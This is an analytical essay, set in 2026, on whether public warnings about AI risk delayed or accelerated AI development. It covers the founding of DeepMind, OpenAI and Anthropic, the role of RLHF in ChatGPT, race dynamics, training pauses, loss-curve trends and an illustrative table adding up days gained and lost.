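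The company heads called for slower development that September, but the statement may not have been the reason. Amodei's first concern in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. Nolan reports that July's break-in at Hugging Face had caused widespread alarm inside the companies. Many signatories were probably responding to the same events as their bosses.

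The statement's direct effect on AI milestones was therefore probably close to zero. It may have made later pauses easier by assuring managers that their own and their rivals' staff took the danger seriously. Progress on the international tools it asked for has been slow. In September the White House took steps towards an incident-reporting hotline with China, which Amodei applauded. A hotline could help the two governments respond to an accident but would not slow a training run.

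## The claims that warnings sped AI up

Many of the employees who asked in July 2026 for a way to slow AI down work at companies created with help from people who worried about AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has warned for about twenty years that powerful AI would end in disaster. On 3 February 2023, Sam Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do everything a human brain can.

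Smoking Robot (2023), a newsletter that reproduced the remark, took it as a retort to Yudkowsky's criticism, so Altman may have exaggerated to tease him. But Altman also gave reasons, writing that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funded and been "critical in the decision to start openai".

### Founders and first investors

Good evidence supports the DeepMind story. In 2010 Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to the venture capitalist Peter Thiel, who became the company's first major investor, according to DT Next's *DoomsdAI*, a reprint of a New York Times profile. *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (Landau-Taylor, 2025) adds that Thiel was a donor to Yudkowsky's institute, and that Jaan Tallinn, another important donor to the movement, also invested early in DeepMind. Google bought DeepMind in 2014.

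That purchase helped lead to OpenAI. Elon Musk disliked that Google had so much AI talent, and he thought its co-founder Larry Page did not care about safety. Fortune (2023) reports that Musk urged Ilya Sutskever to leave Google in 2015 and become OpenAI's chief scientist. Earlier that year, both men had signed an open letter on AI safety at a conference held by the Future of Life Institute. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, the main funder of effective altruism, directed $30 million to OpenAI. Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI over safety and founded Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic soon received $500 million from FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange run by the effective altruist Sam Bankman-Fried.

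These people would have been hard to replace at the time. Altman recalls that in 2014 people were afraid to talk to him because he wanted to start an AGI project (Fortune, 2025). His account makes him look like a pioneer, but if it is accurate, few others were ready to found or fund such a company.

However, DeepMind already existed when Yudkowsky introduced its founders to an investor, and they might have found another. Google had hired Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton before OpenAI existed, and Facebook had opened an AI laboratory under Yann LeCun, who has never shared the fear of extinction. In 2017 Google's researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Companies like these had commercial reasons to build larger models eventually.

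Falling costs would have made it easier for them. If they had been less willing than OpenAI to spend money on an unproven idea, they could have waited until it became cheap enough:

delay = time for the cost to halve × log₂(OpenAI's budget ÷ the cautious company's budget)

If the cost of training a model of a given ability halved every year, a company willing to spend a quarter as much as OpenAI would train the same model two years later, and one willing to spend a sixteenth as much would train it four years later. These numbers are invented, and a cautious company would probably have raised its budget once a small model sold well.

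Few estimates of the speed-up have been published. Marginal Revolution's *EA, AI, and the rationality community* (2023) quotes a claim from a LessWrong discussion between Oliver Habryka and Ben Pace that the community had "a quite large counterfactual effect on AI timelines", but the quotation includes no number. In another online debate that year, a critic guessed that Anthropic's existence had brought advanced AI three to five months closer, mostly by pushing OpenAI to release ChatGPT and GPT-4 sooner. The critic's opponent replied that releasing a product some months early does not bring later milestones forward by the same amount.

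The founding of all three companies probably had a larger effect than that. It plausibly sped AI up by between six months and three years, though this is a guess. Risk advocacy doesn't account for all of the speed-up, because the founders also wanted to build AGI for its benefits, and for money and fame.

### Fear as advertising

Another claim is that investors take warnings about AI's dangers as evidence that it is powerful. Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024) counts some people who warn of extinction among the industry's biggest champions. As Alexander summarises the cynical version, customers are supposed to conclude that software clever enough to kill everyone would also be useful in their office.

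Academic work on AI hype gives this some support. *Generative AI Adoption in Postsecondary Education, AI Hype, and ChatGPT's Launch* (Pedersen, 2024) treats both dread and awe as part of hype. Pedersen and an assistant looked at 55 articles from The Globe and Mail and The Economist that mentioned ChatGPT and touched on education. They found the theme of overwhelming capabilities in 27 of them, and vulnerability, fear or existential risk in 19. But the counts do not show whether the fear made anyone buy a subscription or invest in a company.

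Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 is a more direct test. Its filing warned that AI might end the world, as Shultz (2026) notes in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, and investors still bought the shares. They clearly tolerated the warning, but that does not mean it attracted them, since American law requires companies to disclose serious risks and the same filing reported impressive revenue.

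The advertising claim is much more convincing for the years before AI companies had popular products. In 2010 an investor had little reason to think about AGI unless someone argued that it was possible and would change everything. But ChatGPT was open to anyone by the end of 2022, months before the pause letter, and it gained a million users within days. Warnings since then have probably added little to what customers and investors could see for themselves, and there seems to be no published estimate of how much money those warnings brought in.

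Landau-Taylor predicts that if campaigners convince the US government that AI is the key to humanity's future, it will develop AI for military purposes instead of regulating it to a halt. He says the government has done this with every powerful new technology it took seriously in the past hundred years, and he expects the same researchers to continue the same work in military laboratories.

Nearly two years after Landau-Taylor made his prediction, private companies still build the frontier models. When Anthropic's hacking model frightened officials in 2026, they responded with export controls and restrictions on customers, which delayed access. But Trump put his Super Intelligence Force under the director of national intelligence, and Landau-Taylor set no date for his prediction, so it could still come true.

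### Recruits who came for safety

Warnings also brought people into the field. Landau-Taylor writes that from 2015, the leaders of AI companies spoke and recruited at effective altruism conferences with the organisers' full support. Leading advocates began to criticise those companies publicly only in 2022. Many recruits first encountered the subject through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction. The New York Times reporter who profiled him routinely meets employees of top AI companies who say it inspired their careers.

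*What just happened?*, an essay by a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021, describes how Dario Amodei pushed to scale up OpenAI's language models, partly on the grounds that safety research needed more capable ones. He told the journalist Karen Hao in 2019 that he wanted a model strong enough for "a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences". He later led the effort to train GPT-3 on 10,000 chips. Before leaving OpenAI, he also released a paper on scaling laws, which describe the regular way models improve with size. The paper helped persuade academics that AGI was plausible.

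By 2021, John Schulman, who had co-written an early paper on AI safety, was working on WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet. The essay's author remembers him arguing that models would be more honest if they could look things up. Several researchers who cared about alignment joined the project. ChatGPT grew out of it, and a team member later described the chatbot as "WebGPT minus the Web".

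Some people who move from safety work to an AI company don't do capabilities work. Joe Carlsmith, who had led research on AI risk at Open Philanthropy, moved to Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its model Claude (Carlsmith, 2025, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*). A model with a better character may be both safer and easier to sell, so it is hard to say how much his work speeds AI up.

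The effect of these recruits depends on how replaceable they were. The rough calculation used for people who refuse capabilities jobs also implies that 500 ordinary engineers drawn in by the warnings would speed AI up by less than three days per year. Amodei and Schulman were harder to replace, because they arrived when few researchers believed that AGI was within reach, and a believer who could also run a large project was rare. The talent claim is therefore strong for a few dozen early recruits but weak for the thousands who apply now. Much of what the early recruits achieved is also part of the speed-up from founding OpenAI and Anthropic, so it should not be counted twice.

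### Human feedback and the chatbot

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the clearest case of safety research with a commercial by-product. People compare a model's answers, and a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer. Developers then reward the first model for answers that the second rates highly. Paul Christiano and other safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind hoped to use it to teach AI systems goals that are hard to write as rules.

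A series of papers began with simple behaviours in toy environments and moved on to language models, leading to InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained to follow instructions. *What just happened?* argues that a far-sighted researcher trying to maximise capabilities would have done little differently. It calls the launch of ChatGPT, which used the same techniques, one of the events that most accelerated AI, because it drew many billions of dollars into the field.

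Christiano has defended the work. He thinks ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it to imitate good conversations, without human feedback. The essay disputes this by citing OpenAI's finding that testers preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size. The essay treats the larger model as already trained on good examples, but the sentence it quotes from OpenAI mentions only GPT-3. If OpenAI meant the ordinary GPT-3, the result shows that training a model to follow instructions helps a great deal, but not that human feedback works better than imitation.

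The essay also cites Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which it says lacked such training and produced "fairly unhinged outputs". The comparison suggests that human feedback made ChatGPT more pleasant to use, but doesn't prove it, because Bing differed from ChatGPT in other ways too.

Christiano also argued that avoiding human feedback would create an overhang, in which people would underestimate AI for longer and then rush to invest once they saw what it could do, making progress faster and more abrupt. The essay answers that doing things earlier usually lets people do more later. It also points out that safety researchers used this argument to defend speeding up one ingredient of AI after another, each time assuming that some other ingredient would remain scarce. An overhang could offset some of the speed-up from ChatGPT, but it would have to be very large to offset all of it.

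Without safety researchers, companies would still have wanted models that followed instructions. Google had shown a conversational model called LaMDA in 2021 but had not released it to the public. Someone would probably have turned such a model into a popular product. But as the essay rightly points out, the people most likely to launch a chatbot if OpenAI did not were also researchers who said they were motivated by alignment, and they too excused their work by saying that someone else would do it. Anthropic, for example, was keeping its own chatbot private. An estimate of the whole movement's effect therefore has to assume a world without Anthropic's chatbot as well as OpenAI's.

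Without either of them, a popular chatbot might have come six months to two years later. This is another guess, and the delay overlaps heavily with the effect of founding the companies. AI capabilities would have been delayed less than the product, because Google was already training large models.

### The fear that someone worse will get there first

Warnings about AI can also give people a reason to race. The usual comparison is with the physicist Leo Szilard, who realised in 1933 that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible. *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, by henryaj, compares him with Amodei and recounts how Szilard kept his findings quiet and urged colleagues to do the same. When Szilard came to fear a German bomb, he helped write the letter that Albert Einstein signed and sent to President Roosevelt in August 1939. The United States built the bomb, and Germany never came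 close to building one.

The letter had less effect than this story suggests. Roosevelt set up a committee, which at first got $6,000 for experiments. The large American programme began only after British scientists concluded in 1941 that a bomb was practical. Without the letter, the United States would probably still have started a programme, though perhaps later.

OpenAI has a similar origin. In Daniel Kokotajlo's account, reported by Windows Central, Demis Hassabis planned to build AGI first at DeepMind and use Google's lead to work on making it safe. Musk, Altman and Sutskever feared that Hassabis would become a "dictator using AGI", so they founded a rival, and some of its staff later left to form Anthropic. Kokotajlo joined OpenAI years after these events, so his account is second-hand, but it fits what Musk has said about Google.

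Altman still uses this argument. In 2025, the podcaster Theo Von asked him whether AI should slow down, and he replied that if OpenAI did not move quickly, someone else would, perhaps someone less mindful of the consequences (Fortune, 2025). Nate Soares criticises such reasoning in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026). He is not sure whether it can be right to build a dangerous technology because others would build it less safely, but he thinks anyone who does so has an even greater duty to change the circumstances that force the choice.

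Some of the people who warned about a race tried to prevent one. In 2017 Amodei hired Page Hedley to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. According to Alexander, who cites the New Yorker, Hedley proposed a coalition of AI companies that would eventually work with an international body modelled on NATO. Hedley recalls that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how the company could raise more money and win.

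Brockman's questions suggest that OpenAI would have raced even if nobody there had feared that the wrong group would win. Fear of China and the hope of profit would also have pushed companies forward. The warnings probably mattered most by splitting researchers among three competing companies, when one company might otherwise have kept a comfortable lead for longer. That effect could be large, but it is already counted in the speed-up from founding OpenAI and Anthropic.

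### Did the strategy fail on its own terms?

Landau-Taylor argues that the movement warning about AI risk caused what it wanted to prevent. He compares it with environmentalists whose opposition to nuclear power led to more coal-burning power stations. In 2013 he asked two of the movement's leaders, including the head of Yudkowsky's institute, whether publicity about AI risk might inspire people to build AI faster. He recalls that both thought this entirely plausible, and neither argued that the benefits would outweigh the harm. He now admits he was wrong to imagine a race between countries instead of one between American companies.

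His evidence about the founding of AI companies is strong. But he wrote in January 2025, before the laws that now require safety frameworks took effect and before the training pauses of 2026, so his verdict could not include them. He also argues that delay would not help, because American institutions are getting worse at handling difficult problems. Even if he is right, that doesn't show whether the warnings delayed AI or sped it up.

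Williams instead complains that effective altruism is too close to AI companies to stop them and too open to handing the future to AI. He wants humanists to take the lead. Anthropic's listing added to the movement's ties to AI companies. Shultz writes that it made billionaires and multimillionaires of employees who are effective altruists or at least sympathetic to the movement, and such people could lose a lot of money if AI development halted for a long time.

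*What just happened?* shows how closeness to AI companies can discourage criticism. Its author discovered that they had once voted strongly against an online post about the movement's failure to challenge AI companies, probably for fear of alienating OpenAI. The author also found no public criticism of OpenAI by Christiano from his time there. But Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's public support for him show that ties to a company do not always keep people quiet. If Williams is right, the warnings have slowed AI less than they could have, but that does not mean they sped it up.

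### Why sincerity does not settle it

Alexander argues that the warnings are sincere. He cites the worries of independent academics and points out that in October 2013 Amodei was debating with Yudkowsky how to prevent a catastrophe, when Amodei did not work in technology and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. He adds that frightening people would be a very stupid way to sell AI.

This is a good answer to people who think companies invented the danger to raise their share price or to burden their rivals through regulatory capture. It does not answer Landau-Taylor's argument, which is strongest if the warners meant what they said. Musk helped found OpenAI because he was worried about Google, and Szilard feared a German bomb. Someone who only pretended to have such fears would have had less reason to start a company or give up a career over them. Conversely, a company that exaggerated the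 danger for profit could slow AI down if legislators believed it and passed a strict law.

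## Adding up the effects in both directions

The warnings have caused both delays and speed-ups. To set one against the other, a researcher has to choose a milestone and convert every effect into days. A suitable milestone is the day when AI can do AI research as well as the best humans, and so automate it completely. The sum is then:

net shift = sum of (each delay × its attribution share) − sum of (each speed-up × its attribution share)

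A positive result means that the warnings have pushed the milestone back, and a negative one means that they have brought it forward.

AI had not reached this milestone by early December 2026, so some of the delays are still forecasts. If a law has a one in four chance of passing and would delay the milestone by 60 days, it counts as a delay of 15 days.

The table uses three sets of inputs. Each cell is a number of days multiplied by the share attributed to the warnings. All the figures are illustrative, but they are fairly close to the guesses made for each route, including six months to three years for the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The table leaves out opposition to data centres because the warnings' part in it probably accounts for less than two days of delay.

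| Effect | Favourable to the warnings | Middling | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay: training pauses and government holds of 2026 | 15 × 60% = 9 | 8 × 50% = 4 | 5 × 20% = 1 |
| Delay: lasting monitoring and security rules | 30 × 80% = 24 | 10 × 60% = 6 | 2 × 50% = 1 |
| Delay: waiting periods, voluntary or legal | 60 × 75% = 45 | 15 × 60% = 9 | 0 |
| Delay: jobs refused, results kept secret, early models held back | 20 × 50% = 10 | 10 × 20% = 2 | 5 × 20% = 1 |
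| Speed-up: founding of the three companies, including ChatGPT | 180 × 20% = 36 | 540 × 50% = 270 | 1,095 × 80% = 876 |
| Speed-up: later recruits and publicity | 10 × 50% = 5 | 20 × 50% = 10 | 50 × 60% = 30 |
| **Net shift in days** | **+47** | **−259** | **−903** |

The founding of the companies is the only row that can change the sign of the favourable column's total by itself. Using the middling value for that row lowers the total from +47 days to −187. Using the unfavourable value for any other single row leaves the total above zero, though by only two days when waiting periods are set to zero.

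The total in the middling column becomes positive only if founding the companies sped AI up by less than 22 days, instead of 18 months, or if waiting periods or some stricter law delay the milestone by about 15 months. Most public argument about whether the warnings worked concerns pauses and laws, but their estimated effects so far are small.

A few founders could plausibly move a technology by years when hardly anyone else is working on it. Grace gives the example of Alexander Fleming, who noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria. According to Grace, nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. AI in 2015 was a less extreme case, because Google and Facebook were already paying for research.

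### Why nobody can simply fill in the numbers

Nobody can rerun the 2010s without Eliezer Yudkowsky to see when a good chatbot would have appeared, and comparisons with other technologies are a poor substitute. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* doubts that good historical parallels exist even for the narrower question of whether developers catch up after a pause. A good parallel would need an input like training computation that kept growing until an outside force stopped it. The recombinant DNA moratorium involved no such input. The largest entry in the table therefore depends on opinions about what Google would have done.

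Effects on money, staff and public attitudes also have to be converted into days of AI progress gained or lost before they can be added up. One of the few published conversions is in the discussion of Paul Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, which is about reinforcement learning from human feedback. Christiano accepted that ChatGPT might have added $10 billion to total AI investment of $200–500 billion, or 2–5%. He guessed that this would bring AGI one to two weeks closer, or less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. Allowing for everything else, he thought that not releasing ChatGPT would have slowed AI by one to four weeks.

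That is far less than the founding row assumes, but Christiano was estimating the effect of one product release when OpenAI already existed. Someone who believes that founding OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic mattered no more than this could reach a positive total. Public attitudes can't be converted into days in a similar way, because nobody knows how much delay follows when another tenth of voters become worried. There may be none until Congress votes on something.

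Timing also makes the effects harder to add up, because most of the speed-ups came before 2023 and most of the delays came afterwards. An early speed-up has had years to grow, as when DeepMind's success helped provoke the founding of OpenAI, whose success brought in more investors and rivals. But a head start can also shrink, because chip factories take time to build however quickly researchers work. If half of an 18-month head start disappears this way, the middling entry falls from 270 days to 135, which still outweighs all the delays in that column.

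*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, by the AI safety company Conjecture, argues that speeding up AI development does much more harm than it may appear to. It rejects the arguments that others would soon do the same work anyway and that using existing systems to the full prevents an overhang. People who accept this reasoning should be equally slow to dismiss short delays by assuming that a rival or an overhang will cancel them.

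Some organisations have both sped up and slowed AI development. Amodei describes Anthropic's strategy as "a middle way" between refusing to build AI and building it recklessly. Suppose that founding Anthropic brought the milestone forward by 100 days and its later pauses delayed it by three (both figures are invented). Critics and supporters could each truthfully cite one of these figures, but the company's net effect would be a speed-up of 97 days. Without the warnings, Anthropic might never have been founded, so its pauses might not have happened either.

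Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017 also had mixed effects. It helped OpenAI grow, but it gave people worried about AI risk a vote on who ran the company. Landau-Taylor writes that Holden Karnofsky received a seat on OpenAI's board in return for the grant. Helen Toner, who had worked for Karnofsky, later took the seat and joined the board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in 2023.

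Attribution shares can also add up to more than 100%, as with OpenAI's August halt. Suppose OpenAI would not exist if any one of Elon Musk's money, Ilya Sutskever's talent or the fear of catastrophe had been missing. A simple counterfactual test then gives each of the three 100% of the credit, for a total of 300%.

Game theorists have another method, the Shapley value, which averages what each cause adds over every order in which the causes could arrive. Here the company needed all three causes, so only the last to arrive makes it possible. Each cause comes last in a third of the possible orders, so each gets a third of the credit. For a speed-up of 540 days, fear of catastrophe would account for 180 days instead of all of them. Both methods are reasonable, but using the first for speed-ups and the second for delays will make the warnings look worse than they were.

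Finally, many people who publish estimates have a stake in the answer. Christiano helped develop the training method behind ChatGPT, so a small estimate of its effect suits him. Lifland wants a pause, and his small estimates for Anthropic's measures strengthen the case for larger measures. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, because Anthropic removed it. The company said the information could accelerate other developers. If so, removing it may have slowed them slightly while making the other delays harder to measure.

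Admissions that go against the speaker's interest deserve more weight. Landau-Taylor reports that leading advocates have said they regret their role in launching the AI companies, though he is a critic and does not name the advocates.

### Progress sped up while the warnings were loudest

How fast AI is improving can be measured, but that doesn't replace adding up the effects of the warnings. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's record of perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), analysed this record for METR. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5. After pretraining, each was tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. The logarithm of perplexity, or loss, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and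 by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster.

The loudest warnings came in the second half of that year, from AI company employees and Jacob Coxon, and then from the heads of the companies. The break in the trend came five months before the employees published *Pacing the Frontier*, so these warnings cannot have caused it, though a critic might conclude that warning people about AI speeds up its development.

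The faster progress does not show that the warnings failed, either. OpenAI's graph shows the loss falling seven times faster than before, but it can't show how fast the loss would have fallen without the warnings. If it would have fallen eight times faster than before, the warnings slowed AI down, and if it would have fallen six times faster, they sped AI up.

The jump may also have causes unrelated to the warnings. The pseudonymous gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed for two years to scale up pretraining, then fixed the problem and could also use computing power it had been unable to exploit. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If gw is right, part of the jump came from an overhang that built up without anyone deciding to pause.

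The earlier, flatter part of the graph could mislead people in the opposite direction. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. OpenAI's models improved a lot in those years through later stages of training, which this measure leaves out, so someone who looked only at the loss might think the 2023 pause letter had worked. Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI's test sample is small and that a change in how its models split text into fragments might affect the scores.

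By contrast, measures that include later training show progress speeding up. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one score. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that from April 2024 the best score rose almost twice as fast as before. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning to work through problems in steps.

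*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread that began in 2024, breaks the trend down by company. OpenAI accounted for most of the 2024 acceleration, and Anthropic did not accelerate until late 2025. Each company roughly doubled its pace once. METR credits AI-assisted research for most of Anthropic's continuing speed, while nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic simply benefited later from large-scale reinforcement learning. Neither explanation directly involves the warnings.

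Forecasts are no easier to interpret. On 16 August 2026, two days before OpenAI disclosed its first halt, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the three, gave even odds that AI would match the best human researchers before 2029. By 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expected this to happen in 2027, unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026).

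OpenAI had halted training twice by then, but the forecasters had changed their minds mainly because of METR's report on Anthropic. They calculated that AI was already making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been, which even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance. This surprise was large enough to hide any effect of a halt lasting a few days or weeks. The August forecast is therefore not a reliable guide to what would have happened without the halts, though taken as one, it would suggest that they brought the milestone forward by a year or more.

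The new forecasts could also be wrong. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Mowshowitz warns that past observations are noisy and that small changes in acceleration can move the date a lot.

Such comparisons can change quickly, as they did for an older forecast, *AI 2027*. This scenario, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and others, was itself a warning about how fast AI might develop. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that measured progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised this to about 75%. The scenario may have been too fast, so the gap does not mean warnings had slowed AI by a quarter or a third. By November, Lifland and colleagues thought AI's help with research was five months ahead of the scenario.

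### Is a day of delay worth more near the end?

People who want time to make AI safe often think that a day just before dangerous capabilities arrive is more useful than a day ten years earlier. By then, safety researchers can study models much more like the ones they fear, more people take the problem seriously, and AI can do some of the safety work. In 2016 researchers had no such models to study, and few governments were interested.

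This argument can change how people judge the warnings even if the dates stay the same. In the middling column, the delays come to 21 days and the speed-ups to 280. If all the delays are late, all the speed-ups were early, and a late day is worth *w* early ones, then:

value of the net shift, in early days = 21 × *w* − 280

The result is positive if a late day is worth more than about 13 early ones. If a late day is worth five early ones, the warnings cause a net loss equivalent to 175 early days. Regardless of this weighting, the milestone arrives 259 days sooner than without the warnings.

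A day of research may also produce more progress if it comes later. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains how much faster researchers must be working if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress at Anthropic. Progress comes from both computing power and better methods, so if AI speeds up only the methods, they must improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Better methods in turn require both researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally, Cotra's simple model squares that speedup, so researchers must work about four to nine times as fast.

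She thinks the true figure might now be about ten, because the easiest ideas are gone. If AI progress is now twice as fast, a one-day delay holds back about twice as much new capability as before. Safety researchers can then gain more from the delay, but it also postpones more of AI's benefits.

How much extra weight a delay deserves depends on how soon dangerous AI follows it. The pauses of 2026 came late if dangerous AI arrives in 2027, but if it arrives in 2040, they lose most of that extra weight. A company can also pause too early. If it is three months ahead of its rivals and gives up six weeks of that lead now, it may not have those six weeks to spare when its models are more dangerous.

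Lifland doubts that even an extra year or two would be enough. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and probably an international agreement. If he is right, a few weeks of delay late in development would help mainly by making a longer slowdown easier to arrange. If institutions are getting worse, as Landau-Taylor believes, a day of delay that comes later could even be worth less than an earlier one.

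Late speed-ups should get the same extra weight as late delays. If founding three rival companies also shortened the final stretch of development by 20 days, and half of that effect is attributed to the warnings, then the warnings shortened it by ten days. At a weight of 13, that is as bad as losing 130 early days. The argument from timing therefore counts in the warnings' favor only if they have lengthened the final stretch overall.

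### Published verdicts

Landau-Taylor gives the clearest published verdict. He calls the movement's record at steering AI development "abysmal" and asks who has accelerated AI more than the people warning about it. His case depends almost entirely on the founding of the companies, the most important row in the table, but he gives no estimate in days and does not subtract any delays. Altman also gave no estimate and subtracted no delays when he remarked that Yudkowsky had accelerated AGI more than anyone.

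Frazier was less certain in May 2024. He thought efforts to slow AI had failed so far, but that the next few months would show whether the movement could win popular support for its aims. He judged the campaign for restraint and did not weigh it against the movement's part in founding the companies.

There seems to be no equally clear published case that the warnings have slowed AI overall. Grace argued that slowing AI was possible and worth considering, not that the warnings had slowed it. The forecasters' estimates each cover a single measure. Gould and Bostock, for example, calculate the effect a waiting period would have, but leave out the history of the company adopting it.

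The best available case for a net delay combines Christiano's estimate with Lifland's. If the warnings sped up AI mainly by leading to the release of ChatGPT, and that release sped it up by one to four weeks, a binding waiting period that delayed automated AI research by two months would outweigh the effect. But this comparison leaves out the founding of the companies and counts the delay from a law that Congress has not passed.

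### Evidence that would narrow the range

Internal company records would help most with the pauses. A company's plans from before an incident would show when it meant to start a training run. Its computing logs would show what its chips were used for instead, and its managers' messages might show how often they mentioned the risk of losing control. METR's work at Anthropic shows that outsiders can see such sensitive evidence. But the public still cannot check most of the evidence that persuaded METR, and METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

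Published loss curves are less useful for measuring short pauses. At the pace since February 2026 (0.156 a year), OpenAI's loss falls by about 0.006 in two weeks and 0.001 in three days. A graph of 13 models, released at irregular intervals, cannot reliably show such small changes. OpenAI might be able to detect them by measuring more often and on a larger sample of test data.

Comparisons between companies could partly make up for the lack of a control group. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) now provides Anthropic's loss curve as well. The two companies' scores depend on different data and methods, so comparing them directly would mean little, but researchers could compare how each company's pace changes. If OpenAI's pace fell by 10% in the months around a halt while a company that kept training sped up by 5%, the halt would seem to have slowed OpenAI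 by about 15 percentage points.

However, nostalgebraist's comparison shows that companies can double their pace at different times for their own reasons. One company's halt may also slow rivals in the United States and China that learn from its models, so their progress doesn't reliably show what would have happened without the halt.

Forecasters could help by publishing two dates before a law or pause begins, one assuming it happens and one assuming it does not. The November forecasts already assume no substantial slowdown, so they could serve as a baseline for a law in 2027, but they are too uncertain to be used to detect a delay of a few weeks. Forecasts of nearer events, such as the start of a company's next training run, would be easier to check.

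None of this would reveal much about the founding of the companies, which is the largest source of uncertainty in the total. Old emails, investors' notes and Google's research budgets from 2010 to 2022 might show who else was ready to fund DeepMind or train a large language model, and when. The estimated speed-up from the foundings ranges from six months to three years. If these records lowered the upper end to one year, they would remove two years of uncertainty, while knowing everything about the 2026 pauses would probably remove less than two weeks.
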